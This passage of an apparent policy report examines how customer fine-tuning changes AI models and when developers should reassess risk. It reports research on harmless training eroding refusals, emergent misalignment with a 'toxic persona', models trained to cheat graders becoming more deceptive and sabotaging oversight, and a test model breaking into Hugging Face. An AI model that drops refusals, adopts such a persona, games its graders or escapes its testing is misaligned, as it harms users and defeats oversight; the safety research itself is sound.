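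Some later evidence for the amplification view is quite thin. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tested a one-billion-parameter model at 13 points during reinforcement learning on school arithmetic. First-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%. They also trained simple classifiers to detect arithmetic mistakes from the model's internal activity, which worked about equally well at every point. They concluded that training had changed which answers the model gave but not how it represented mistakes.

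The share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, but the test used 128 problems, so the difference is about three problems. The first checkpoint came after 200 training steps, so the study could also have missed earlier changes.

### Ways past a zero success rate

A grader that gives partial credit can help a model learn a task that it always fails at first. Sun and colleagues tested this with programming puzzles in a language they had invented, so the model could not have seen solutions before. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts at each. Training with a pass/fail reward produced no improvement. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. This helped at first, but progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no complete solutions.

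After the switch to the pass/fail reward, that partly trained model's success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%. The final model solved all the test puzzles, which came from the same narrow family as the 742 training puzzles. In separate experiments, trained models still struggled with problems that required a qualitatively different approach.

OpenAI's warning about a 0% success rate therefore applies to the grader's score, which may differ from the success rate on the full task. Graders in OpenAI's service can return fractions, and Microsoft advises customers to give partial credit and avoid rewards that are too sparse. A customer could probably imitate Sun and colleagues' method by running two jobs with different graders. A developer that tests only with a pass/fail grader may therefore underestimate what its customers can reach.

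A few worked solutions can also provide the first successes. Cai and colleagues looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 such problems, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that their base models had failed to solve. They failed on 350 problems in total, so these must include 38 that their base models could solve.

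The worked solutions may account for only part of this gain, because Cai and colleagues also chose the reinforcement-learning problems by difficulty. Two of the three tests also came from the AIME, a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Someone guessing at random 256 times per question would get 23% of the questions right at least once, so some of the problems that became "solvable" may just reflect lucky guesses.

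The recipe requires a service that offers both supervised and reinforcement tuning on the same base model. OpenAI's self-serve customers apparently had no supervised option for o4-mini, the one model they could train by reinforcement. Amazon offers both methods for its Nova models, so its customers may combine them.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can produce new abilities by improving small steps that the model can already do, until it can combine them into solutions that were missing before. If a task has ten independent steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it completes the whole task about 0.6% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Greater reliability at each step can therefore look like a new ability on the whole task.

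*Select and Improve* (2026) tested models on chains of algebra problems in which each part used the previous result. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts if supervised training had included two-part chains. When the supervised data contained no chains, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual parts.

The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the base model already is to solving the task. The training makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve, and may produce new behaviour on problems slightly too hard for it. If that is right, a developer should worry most about tasks that its model narrowly fails.

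### Tasks that need several steps with tools

Most of these studies had models answer in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) instead gave a seven-billion-parameter model a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then that person's nationality. The researchers trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on expert demonstrations, using the same 200 questions. They then gave each model 64 attempts, each with up to five rounds of searching.

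On 100 sequential questions, the base model solved 77, the reinforcement-trained model 81 and the supervised one 73. The reinforcement-trained model solved five questions that the base model could not, and failed one that the base model could solve. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning expands what the model can solve, because a split at least that uneven would happen about 22% of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The evidence that it outperforms supervised training is stronger. The reinforcement-trained model solved nine questions that the supervised model could not, and failed one that the supervised model could solve. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time. On mathematics questions without the tool, reinforcement learning made no net difference.

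Wu, Xuan and colleagues found roughly the reverse in mathematics. When they trained the same base model on the same dataset by both methods, supervised training maintained or increased the number of problems the model could solve on all six tests, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. So a developer can't assume that the same method will always let customers reach the higher capability.

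*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) also found that training can extend what tool-using models solve. It attributes the gains mainly to carrying out long tasks and recovering from errors, and less to better individual actions. The advantage shrank or reversed when the model had fewer rounds to act. A developer that shortens its tests to save money could miss most of the improvement.

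### What customers report and what services allow

The companies that sell reinforcement fine-tuning have published little evidence of what it achieves for customers. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, its launch post for o4-mini training, claimed that Accordance had improved performance on tax and accounting work by 40%. The post doesn't name the test or give a starting score. The 40% could be a relative gain, such as a rise from 50% to 70%, or a gain in percentage points, such as a rise from 50% to 90%. Muralidharan writes that DraftWise, a legal technology company, used the method on Microsoft's platform to improve models that draft and review contracts, but gives no figures. Neither claim helps settle the dispute over whether the method adds ability, because that would require results over many attempts.

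The services also limit which tasks a customer can train for. OpenAI offered the method only to verified organisations, and their test sets could have at most 1,000 examples. Customers could combine exact matching, OpenAI models and Python code as graders, but at launch OpenAI did not support graders outside its own systems. A customer with a private testing laboratory, for instance, could not have connected it directly to the training loop, but could have put earlier results into the data file.

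Microsoft gives customers more options. In April 2026, it added three GPT-4.1 models as graders. Its guidance mentions endpoint-based graders, which presumably send answers to a server the customer runs. Microsoft also describes how to train models that use tools, and advises customers to try their graders on o4-mini before moving to larger models. The experiments with search tools and partial credit are therefore closer to what Microsoft's customers can do now than to what OpenAI first offered.

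## Changes in behaviour that the customer did not ask for

Training a model for one task can also change how it responds to unrelated requests, including ones it used to refuse.

### Ability and tendency

A model's ability is what it can do when it complies with a request, and its tendency is what it usually does when asked. A developer can release a model because it lacks a dangerous ability, or because it has the ability but almost always refuses to use it.

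A user who wants harmful help needs the model both to comply and to be right:

$$P(\text{harmful help}) = P(\text{complies}) \times P(\text{correct} \mid \text{complies})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model complies with 1% of dangerous virology questions and answers 80% of those correctly. A user then gets correct answers to 0.8% of the questions. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 30%, that share rises to 24%, even though the model is no more accurate when it complies.

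Tests on a helpful-only model measure the second factor. If that factor is low enough on its own, weaker refusals do little harm. A developer that relies on refusals depends on both factors, and needs the first to stay low in tuned models too. Customers can deliberately remove refusals to reach a hidden ability, but fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that harmless training suppressed refusals in models that take sound as input, even though the models could still detect harmful requests.

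### Weaker refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models on three public data sets that ordinary customers might use. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama-2-7b-Chat with Meta's recommended settings, each for one pass through the data.

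They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5, the most harmful score.

| Model | Training data | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
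| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

Refusals weakened more consistently for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other harmful requests. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make the weight updates larger and less stable, generally weakened refusals more. More passes through the data did not always have this effect.

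Mixing examples of refusals into the training data helped only partly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses was 21.8% with 250 examples added to Alpaca and 22.1% with 1,000, still about four times the rate before tuning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may conflict with training it to refuse.

Both models are long out of date, but newer ones show the same weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K substantially weakened their safety, though less than harmful data did. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, with nothing in it that would teach a model to comply with dangerous requests. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless training disrupts a mechanism near the model's output that steers harmful requests towards a refusal,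 which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to restore. These results come from small open models, so they are a poor guide to how much fine-tuning would weaken the safety of GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Harmful answers to unrelated questions

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw. The flaws were neither requested nor disclosed. The tuned model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make quick money. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* published their paper in January 2026.

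Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control data sets, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned. Since the second control had the same answers as the original data, Betley and colleagues suggested that the effect depends on the malicious intent that the answers imply.

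The teaching control can produce more misalignment than it first appeared to. Dubiński and colleagues repeated it with GPT-4.1 and got almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary test questions, but when they wrapped the questions in text about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o the figure was only 0.3%.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the original result and extended it to bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each question. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent towards people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

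Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the fields tested made it broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers did not. For example, after training on bad car advice, the model suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot by reading the data. A helpful-only GPT-4o was affected about as much as the ordinary version, so the effect does not depend on removing refusals.

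### Graders that reward wrong answers

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, on the reasoning model o3-mini. They wrote one grader that rewarded accurate answers and another that rewarded inaccurate ones, and used them on insecure code and on health, legal and car advice. The models rewarded for inaccurate answers became more misaligned and less coherent as training continued, so the researchers reported the latest version of each that gave less than 5% incoherent answers. Many of these versions were significantly misaligned, and the effect was stronger when training started from a helpful-only o3-mini.

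This result rules out one explanation of the earlier results, that in supervised training the tuned model copied a malicious character from the model instructed to write the bad answers. Here, the grader returned only a score, so the malicious behaviour must have been easy to reach from what o3-mini had already learned. Some of the misaligned models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

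A customer is unlikely to reward bad medical advice on purpose, but might well write a grader that a model can satisfy by cheating. In a preliminary study of this case, Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems. The models became more likely to deceive, make things up and sabotage oversight, though they did not become broadly misaligned, scoring 0% on the main test.

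### Why narrow training has broad effects

To explain the effect, Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity into millions of simpler patterns called features. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on lines spoken by morally questionable characters. When they increased this feature's activity in the original GPT-4o, the model became misaligned, and reducing it in the tuned models made them less misaligned.

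One proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pre-training, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to write insecure code, so training on insecure code would strengthen that character and lead the model to adopt the rest of its behaviour too.

Later work supports parts of this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Strengthening one feature at a time raised misalignment in untuned models to as much as 62%. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of a model's internal activity before any harmful tuning, which makes that part a better candidate for a cause. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features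 suppress emergent misalignment* reports that tuning also weakens some other features, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour.

These experiments are good evidence that the features can control the behaviour, but weaker evidence about why training strengthens a whole character when a narrow habit of writing bad code would also fit the data. Other researchers put more weight on the intent the data implies, or on the training process itself.

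### How well good data reverses it

Wang and colleagues reversed most of the effect with little further training. They trained the GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code for 35 more steps on secure code, with four examples per step. Its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours had not fully returned to their original level after 180 steps.

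Dubiński and colleagues found that a small part of the effect can survive much more retraining. After training on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, their GPT-4o looked almost entirely normal on the standard questions. But when it was prompted to format its answers as Python code, 0.41% of them were misaligned, compared with none from the untuned model.

Mixing harmless data into the training set worked much less well than retraining afterwards. When 20% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time with the Python prompt, and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% and 2.1% respectively, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. A safety test that used only ordinary questions would have passed nearly all of these models. Dubiński and colleagues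 trained them through OpenAI's service, where some customers can still fine-tune GPT-4.1.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) questions how quick the reversal is. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. At first, about 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and further risky advice no longer brought the misalignment back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. With answers of similar length, most of the rapid reversal disappeared, and the researchers could make the restored model misaligned again. They used one open model, so this doesn't overturn the GPT-4o result, but a customer shouldn't assume that a few dozen good examples will repair a model permanently.

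### Differences between models and between measurements

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tuned eight open models on each of 13 data sets known to cause emergent misalignment. They tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with weapons, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. If a model behaved badly at rate $r$ before tuning and $r'$ after, they recorded the shift as

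$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.5, or half of the largest possible rise. The table gives each model's average shift and the changes in its refusal rate and its scores on ordinary ability tests.

| Model | Average shift | Ability, percentage points | Refusals, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
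| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

A model's tendency to behave badly can change independently of its ability and how often it refuses. Gemma-3-12B behaved worse after tuning even though it refused slightly more often and did slightly better on the ability tests. Ministral's large shift in behaviour is harder to interpret, because some of its bad answers may be mistakes by a less able model. Qwen3.8-27B may have avoided such a shift because the tuning method applied to less of its unusual architecture. Model size made no clear difference.

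The original insecure code had a surprisingly weak effect on these eight models. After training on it, they gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight standard questions an average of 0.00% of the time, to two decimal places, though discrimination did increase. The GPT-4o result therefore doesn't necessarily hold for other models or training settings. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

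Another uncertainty is that small differences between studies may reflect the scoring rather than the models. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored one set of answers with different judge models and slightly different cut-offs, and the share of misaligned answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

### How often ordinary jobs might cause it

Weakened refusals and emergent misalignment can both occur without bad intent, so either could affect any customer. Qi and colleagues give the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor high-school students and trusts the base model's safety training. The company would probably test the tutor on schoolwork and never discover that it had become more willing to help with fraud.

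Weakened refusals are more likely than emergent misalignment in ordinary use, because everyday instructions and mathematics problems are enough to cause them. Emergent misalignment has mostly required data that is wrong throughout. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, and saw mild misalignment when 75% of the code was insecure or 25% of the health advice was wrong. Few customers would knowingly train on data that bad, but the toxic-persona feature was already more active when 5% of the data was bad. Domingues and colleagues found that correct answers to the same prompts caused almost no shift.

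Training on harmless data has also led to misalignment in some cases. When Gupta and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, 5.88% of its coherent answers were misaligned. When they tuned it on crude toilet humour, 4.52% were. Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment after training on ordinary human-written data only when the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

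None of these experiments sampled the jobs that customers run, so we can't use them to estimate how often models become misaligned in practice. Even a very low rate could matter. If one in 10,000 of the hundreds of thousands of models tuned through OpenAI's service became misaligned, that would be tens of models.

For an assessment of severe harm, weakened refusals probably matter more than emergent misalignment. In Domingues and colleagues' tests, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons showed the smallest shifts, and no model's average shift exceeded 0.176. Rao and colleagues likewise found no strong effect on StrongREJECT, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Emergent misalignment mainly makes a model answer innocent questions harmfully, which endangers the customer's own users more than it helps someone trying to build a weapon.

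## When opening access counts as a reason to reassess

Fine-tuning can make a model more capable and less likely to refuse requests, and the developer's tests before release may not have covered either change. Whether the developer must then reassess the model's risks depends largely on its own rules. The big AI companies' safety frameworks include reassessment triggers, which are changes to a model or its deployment that require the developer to assess its risks again. These frameworks differ in how they treat fine-tuning.

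### How an assessment goes out of date

Reachable capability, $R(M) = \max_{j \in J} s(M_j)$, can change when the base model $M$, the set $J$ of permitted training jobs, or the score $s$ changes.

A developer changes $M$ when it runs another round of post-training or distils the model into a smaller one. The old scores were then measured on a different set of weights from the new model's.

Opening a fine-tuning service is a change to the deployment that adds every job the service permits to $J$. Before then, the only member of $J$ is no training at all, so $R(M) = s(M)$, and the score from the release tests is the right number to use. Once the service opens, $R(M)$ may be higher, even though the base model's weights haven't changed. Publishing the weights also changes the deployment, and is the extreme case because $J$ then includes any training that anyone can afford.

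An assessment can become wrong over time even if the developer changes nothing. Users find better prompts and build better tools, which raise $s$. They also find better training recipes. Strictly speaking, a new recipe doesn't change $R(M)$, because the service already permitted those training jobs, but it shows that $R(M)$ was higher than the developer's tests suggested. When Cai and colleagues published their way of alternating worked solutions with reinforcement learning, any service that already offered both methods became a little riskier. Developers deal with this drift through periodic checks.

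### OpenAI's clause on fine-tuning

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its set of rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to release. Under version 2, published in April 2025, staff record their test results in a Capabilities Report and the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The internal Safety Advisory Group reviews both and advises the company's leadership.

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework explicitly mentions fine-tuning. The deployments it covers include any significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model, such as "enabling finetuning, releasing weights, or significant new features". The change counts only if it "makes the existing Capabilities Report or Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applicable".

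Every item on the list is subject to the condition that the deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses. OpenAI can therefore open fine-tuning on a weak model without a new assessment and still follow its rules. In a hypothetical example where the threshold on a test is 60 and the released model scores 15, few people would expect a customer to add 45 points through fine-tuning. If the model scores 50, however, the old report is a poor basis for opening the service.

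At a score of 35, the rule becomes circular, because OpenAI can't decide whether the old report still applies without some idea of how far fine-tuning could raise the score, which is what a reassessment would measure. Version 2 gives no numerical test for such cases and leaves the final decision to the Safety Advisory Group. The words "plausible chance" favour reassessment, since a group that takes them seriously needs evidence to rule out a danger.

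The "or" in the qualifier matters too, because either report can go out of date while the other stays accurate. If OpenAI has already placed a model at High, the level at which it requires strong safeguards before release, fine-tuning might add nothing to the model's ability, and the Capabilities Report would still be accurate. But OpenAI allows a Safeguards Report to claim that malicious users can't get dangerous help because the model refuses and resists attempts to get round its refusals. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data weakened refusals, which undermines this claim. Opening fine-tuning access to such a model is therefore a reason to reassess its safeguards, whether or not its ability changes.

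One of the framework's footnotes seems to favour the opposite conclusion, but it refers to models that "we" fine-tune, which leaves out customers' models. Under the footnote, models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) from a model below High will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. If this covered customers' models too, it would nearly cancel the clause on fine-tuning. OpenAI knows what it trained its own models to do, but when it opens a service, it has to judge models that don't exist yet. The footnote's presumption is probably right for a typical customer's model, but it is little help in judging the most dangerous one.

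OpenAI also says its tests should match the access it expects to give. Testers try to approximate what an adversary could get out of the model, using its strongest settings, the best available software and a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI's example of matching tests to access is fine-tuning the model "if the weights will be released". This leaves out hosted fine-tuning, though the principle covers it because customers can train the model without receiving its weights. A team that followed the example literally could open a model to hosted fine-tuning without ever testing a version fine-tuned for dangerous abilities.

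### Whether the clause still applies

OpenAI is replacing version 2, as The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported on 18 August 2026. The announcement came after an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had also found that its forthcoming model Astra might meet its Critical threshold for cyber attacks, the level above High. The company said outside organisations would help with the revision.

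OpenAI seems to have kept using the old version through the autumn. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, judges Astra under the Preparedness Framework and links to the announcement of the April 2025 update. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published later that month, mentions work on a framework for the safety arguments the company wants to have before training runs. This may or may not be the same project. OpenAI's *Safety* page shows no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November.

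OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes checking whether protections are sufficient for a model's "capabilities and access". "Access" here means what the model can reach, such as tools and the internet, rather than what customers can do to the model, such as fine-tuning it. The clause on fine-tuning was therefore very probably still in force in mid-November 2026, and OpenAI has not said whether the new version will keep it.

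### Google's focus on changed models

Google sells fine-tuning of its Gemini models but doesn't name customer fine-tuning as a reason to reassess their risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a "critical capability assessment" before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It requires another for a later version of the model if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google believes the increase could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

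Both conditions concern $M$. When Google opens fine-tuning on a released Gemini model, the model itself gains no new capabilities, so on a strict reading nothing has happened that calls for an assessment. Each customer's tuned model is arguably a "later version". Under Google's glossary, versions count as the same model if their base capabilities come mainly from the same foundational training run, and a tuned Gemini fits that description. But Google describes checking for material changes after its post-training runs and comparing general benchmark scores. That sounds like a procedure for Google's own versions, and it would be odd to apply it to every customer's job.

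Google considers changes in deployment when it assesses residual risk, the risk left after safeguards. The factors include the scope of the deployment and "capability improvements after the risk assessment". However, Google requires this assessment only for models that have reached one of its thresholds. It treats models below every threshold as acceptable because they shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. Fine-tuning is most likely to push a model over a threshold if the model is already just below it, but such models get no residual risk assessment.

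Google partly addresses this problem in two ways. It sets alert thresholds slightly below its main ones, to catch a model that might cross a main threshold before the next assessment. It also tries to test models with the software, computing power and "other augmentations" that others are likely to use. Google doesn't specify in the framework whether those augmentations include fine-tuning. If they do, its first assessment may already cover the capabilities that Vertex AI customers can reach, and opening the service would not require a new assessment.

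The omission is more noticeable given how Google treats stolen weights. It wants strong security for dangerous models partly because someone who stole the weights could modify them to remove the safeguards. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that permitted fine-tuning by a paying customer can also weaken the safeguards.

### Rules written for regulators

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When OpenAI published it on 28 May, the company said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In the new framework, OpenAI promises to update its safety report on a model covered by the EU AI Act if it has good reason to think that something has "materially undermined" its case for accepting the model's risks.

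OpenAI's examples of reasons to reassess are further post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier use or integration into its own systems, and a serious incident. Opening fine-tuning access fits none of these perfectly, though it could count as riskier use or as post-training by someone else, and the general test is broad enough to include it. OpenAI may have left it out because it had begun closing its self-serve fine-tuning service three weeks earlier.

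OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the report for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. A developer could satisfy that exception by looking only at the released weights, even if customers had spent the six months training the model. The periodic check therefore can't be relied on to catch a change in deployment that was missed earlier.

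OpenAI also records, when it accepts a model's risks, the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons might no longer hold, and this provision could be more useful. At release, it could include "customers can fine-tune this model" among those conditions. The Safety Advisory Group would then not have to decide later, with a product launch waiting, whether opening fine-tuning access was a significant change.

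The table compares the triggers in the three frameworks.

| Framework | Changed model | Changed deployment | Passage of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Updates with unexpectedly significant gains in capability | Fine-tuning, release of weights or significant new features, if an existing report no longer reasonably applies | OpenAI follows new elicitation techniques and reviews its tests as needed |
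| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Further post-training that materially changes capabilities | Use or integration that materially increases risk | Decision every six months on updating the report |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | Material gains that could undermine the case for accepting the risk | None named for models below every threshold | Monitoring after release, with alert thresholds as a buffer |

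Other companies' policies also tend to tie testing to the model's life cycle. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 developers and found that nine set out when or how often to evaluate a model. The usual times were during training, before deployment and after deployment. A company could follow such a schedule and still open fine-tuning access between two rounds of tests.

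### The argument for a new assessment

A developer's own wording settles what it has promised. Whether it ought to reassess is a separate matter, and the case for doing so has four premises:

1. Opening a fine-tuning service enlarges what customers can get from the model.
2. The assessment at release did not put a limit on that larger reach.
3. The service's safeguards do not by themselves make up the difference.
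4. A developer should not offer access whose risks its assessment doesn't cover.

If all four are true, a new assessment is due before the service opens.

The experiments with password-locked models and reinforcement learning are good evidence that, in general, fine-tuning lets customers get a model to do more. The evidence is much weaker for any particular dangerous ability. Some models are too far from a threshold for the gain to matter, and others already perform nearly as well without fine-tuning as they ever will. The premise should therefore include the word "plausibly", as OpenAI's condition does.

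The release assessment may have covered this reach, depending on what the testers did. If they tested a helpful-only model, they measured what customers could get by removing refusals, but not what they could gain by eliciting a hidden ability or rewarding rare successes. If they fine-tuned the model towards dangerous abilities with methods at least as strong as those the service offers, the second premise is false and the argument fails, which would be a good outcome. A developer that expects to sell fine-tuning can do this work before release and open the service later without delay.

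Someone who trusts the safeguards will reject the third premise. The developer of a hosted service can read training data and withdraw tuned models, which may be enough to prevent serious harm. But the developer needs evidence that this is enough for this model and this service, and gathering that evidence is part of a risk assessment. A Safeguards Report written for a model that couldn't be fine-tuned would normally not cover the screening of training files, so even a developer that is right to trust its safeguards has something new to document.

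The argument gives no reason to keep the service closed, and a new assessment might well show that the risk is small.

### Whether every new feature would be a trigger

If fine-tuning access is a reason to reassess a model's risks because it lets customers get more from the model, then a longer input limit, a web search tool or a code interpreter might be one too. Companies make changes like these often, and running months of expert testing for each would greatly slow their releases.

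Some other new features warrant reassessment too. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous information placed in the prompt, so adding a search tool can matter as much as additional training. OpenAI's clause lists "significant new features" alongside fine-tuning. A price cut or a new voice plausibly gives nobody a new dangerous ability and so needs no assessment.

A trigger also need not lead straight to a full assessment. Google first makes a smaller check for material changes, which can include light versions of its dangerous-capability tests, and does a critical capability assessment only if the results warrant one. OpenAI describes "lighter-touch" evaluations for cases in which it has reason to believe that a model's risk profile may have materially changed. Either company could use the same two steps for fine-tuning. Opening access would always prompt a short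 check of whether the old reports still apply. This would also remove the circularity in OpenAI's clause, because the company would no longer need to know whether the risk had materially changed before checking.

The case for that automatic check is stronger for fine-tuning than for most features. A developer can usually test a search tool or a code interpreter in roughly the form that customers will use. With fine-tuning, customers supply the data or the grader, so the developer can't inspect the resulting models in advance.

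### Whether open-weight models make it pointless

Anyone can already download an open-weight model and train it without supervision. A person planning an attack would presumably prefer that to a hosted service whose provider knows who they are and can read their training data. If hosted fine-tuning offers nothing that open weights don't, it adds little risk, and reassessing that risk seems like a waste of effort.

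Both companies allow for this argument. Google counts it in favour of a deployment if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other developers' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also adjust its own safeguards if another developer releases a model at High or Critical without comparable ones, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

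These provisions affect how much risk a company accepts after an assessment, but they don't excuse it from making one, because the objection depends on comparing what people can do with the hosted model to what they can do with the best open one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that both models score 50 untuned and the threshold is 60. If training raises the hosted model to 65 and the open one to 55, only the hosted model crosses the threshold, even though the published scores are identical. The developer can't find this out without estimating $R(M)$.

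Comparing published scores can also understate the objection. Anyone with open weights can fine-tune them using any method and any data, and can run as many jobs as they want. An open model that starts with a score of 45 might therefore end up ahead of a hosted model that starts at 50.

The objection is stronger the older the hosted model is when its developer opens it to fine-tuning, because open models lag behind the best closed ones but eventually catch up with any particular one. It was strongest for OpenAI's self-serve customers in late 2025, who could fine-tune only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini while OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5. It was weaker for Google, whose customers could fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model that the Future of Life Institute chose to represent the company. It is weaker too for any service that offers a new model for fine-tuning on the day of its release. The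 lag also differs between fields, so an open model that matches a closed one in programming may not match it in virology.

### Six cases

The table applies the two-step version of the trigger to real events. A "check" is the short first step, which may lead to a full assessment.

| Event | Date | Change for customers | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI opens supervised tuning of GPT-4o | August 2024 | Can train a model they could previously only prompt | Check |
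| OpenAI launches preference tuning | December 2024 | Get another method in a service that already had supervised tuning | Brief check, if an assessment already covers supervised tuning |
| OpenAI opens reinforcement tuning of o4-mini | May 2025 | Can train a reasoning model with their own graders | Check |
| Amazon announces Nova Forge | December 2025 | Can start from checkpoints with less safety training | Check, very probably a full assessment |
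| Microsoft lists reinforcement tuning of GPT-5 | May 2026 | Can train a stronger OpenAI model, if approved | Check by OpenAI, Microsoft or both |
| OpenAI closes its self-serve service | May 2026 to January 2027 | Lose the ability to train, in stages | None |

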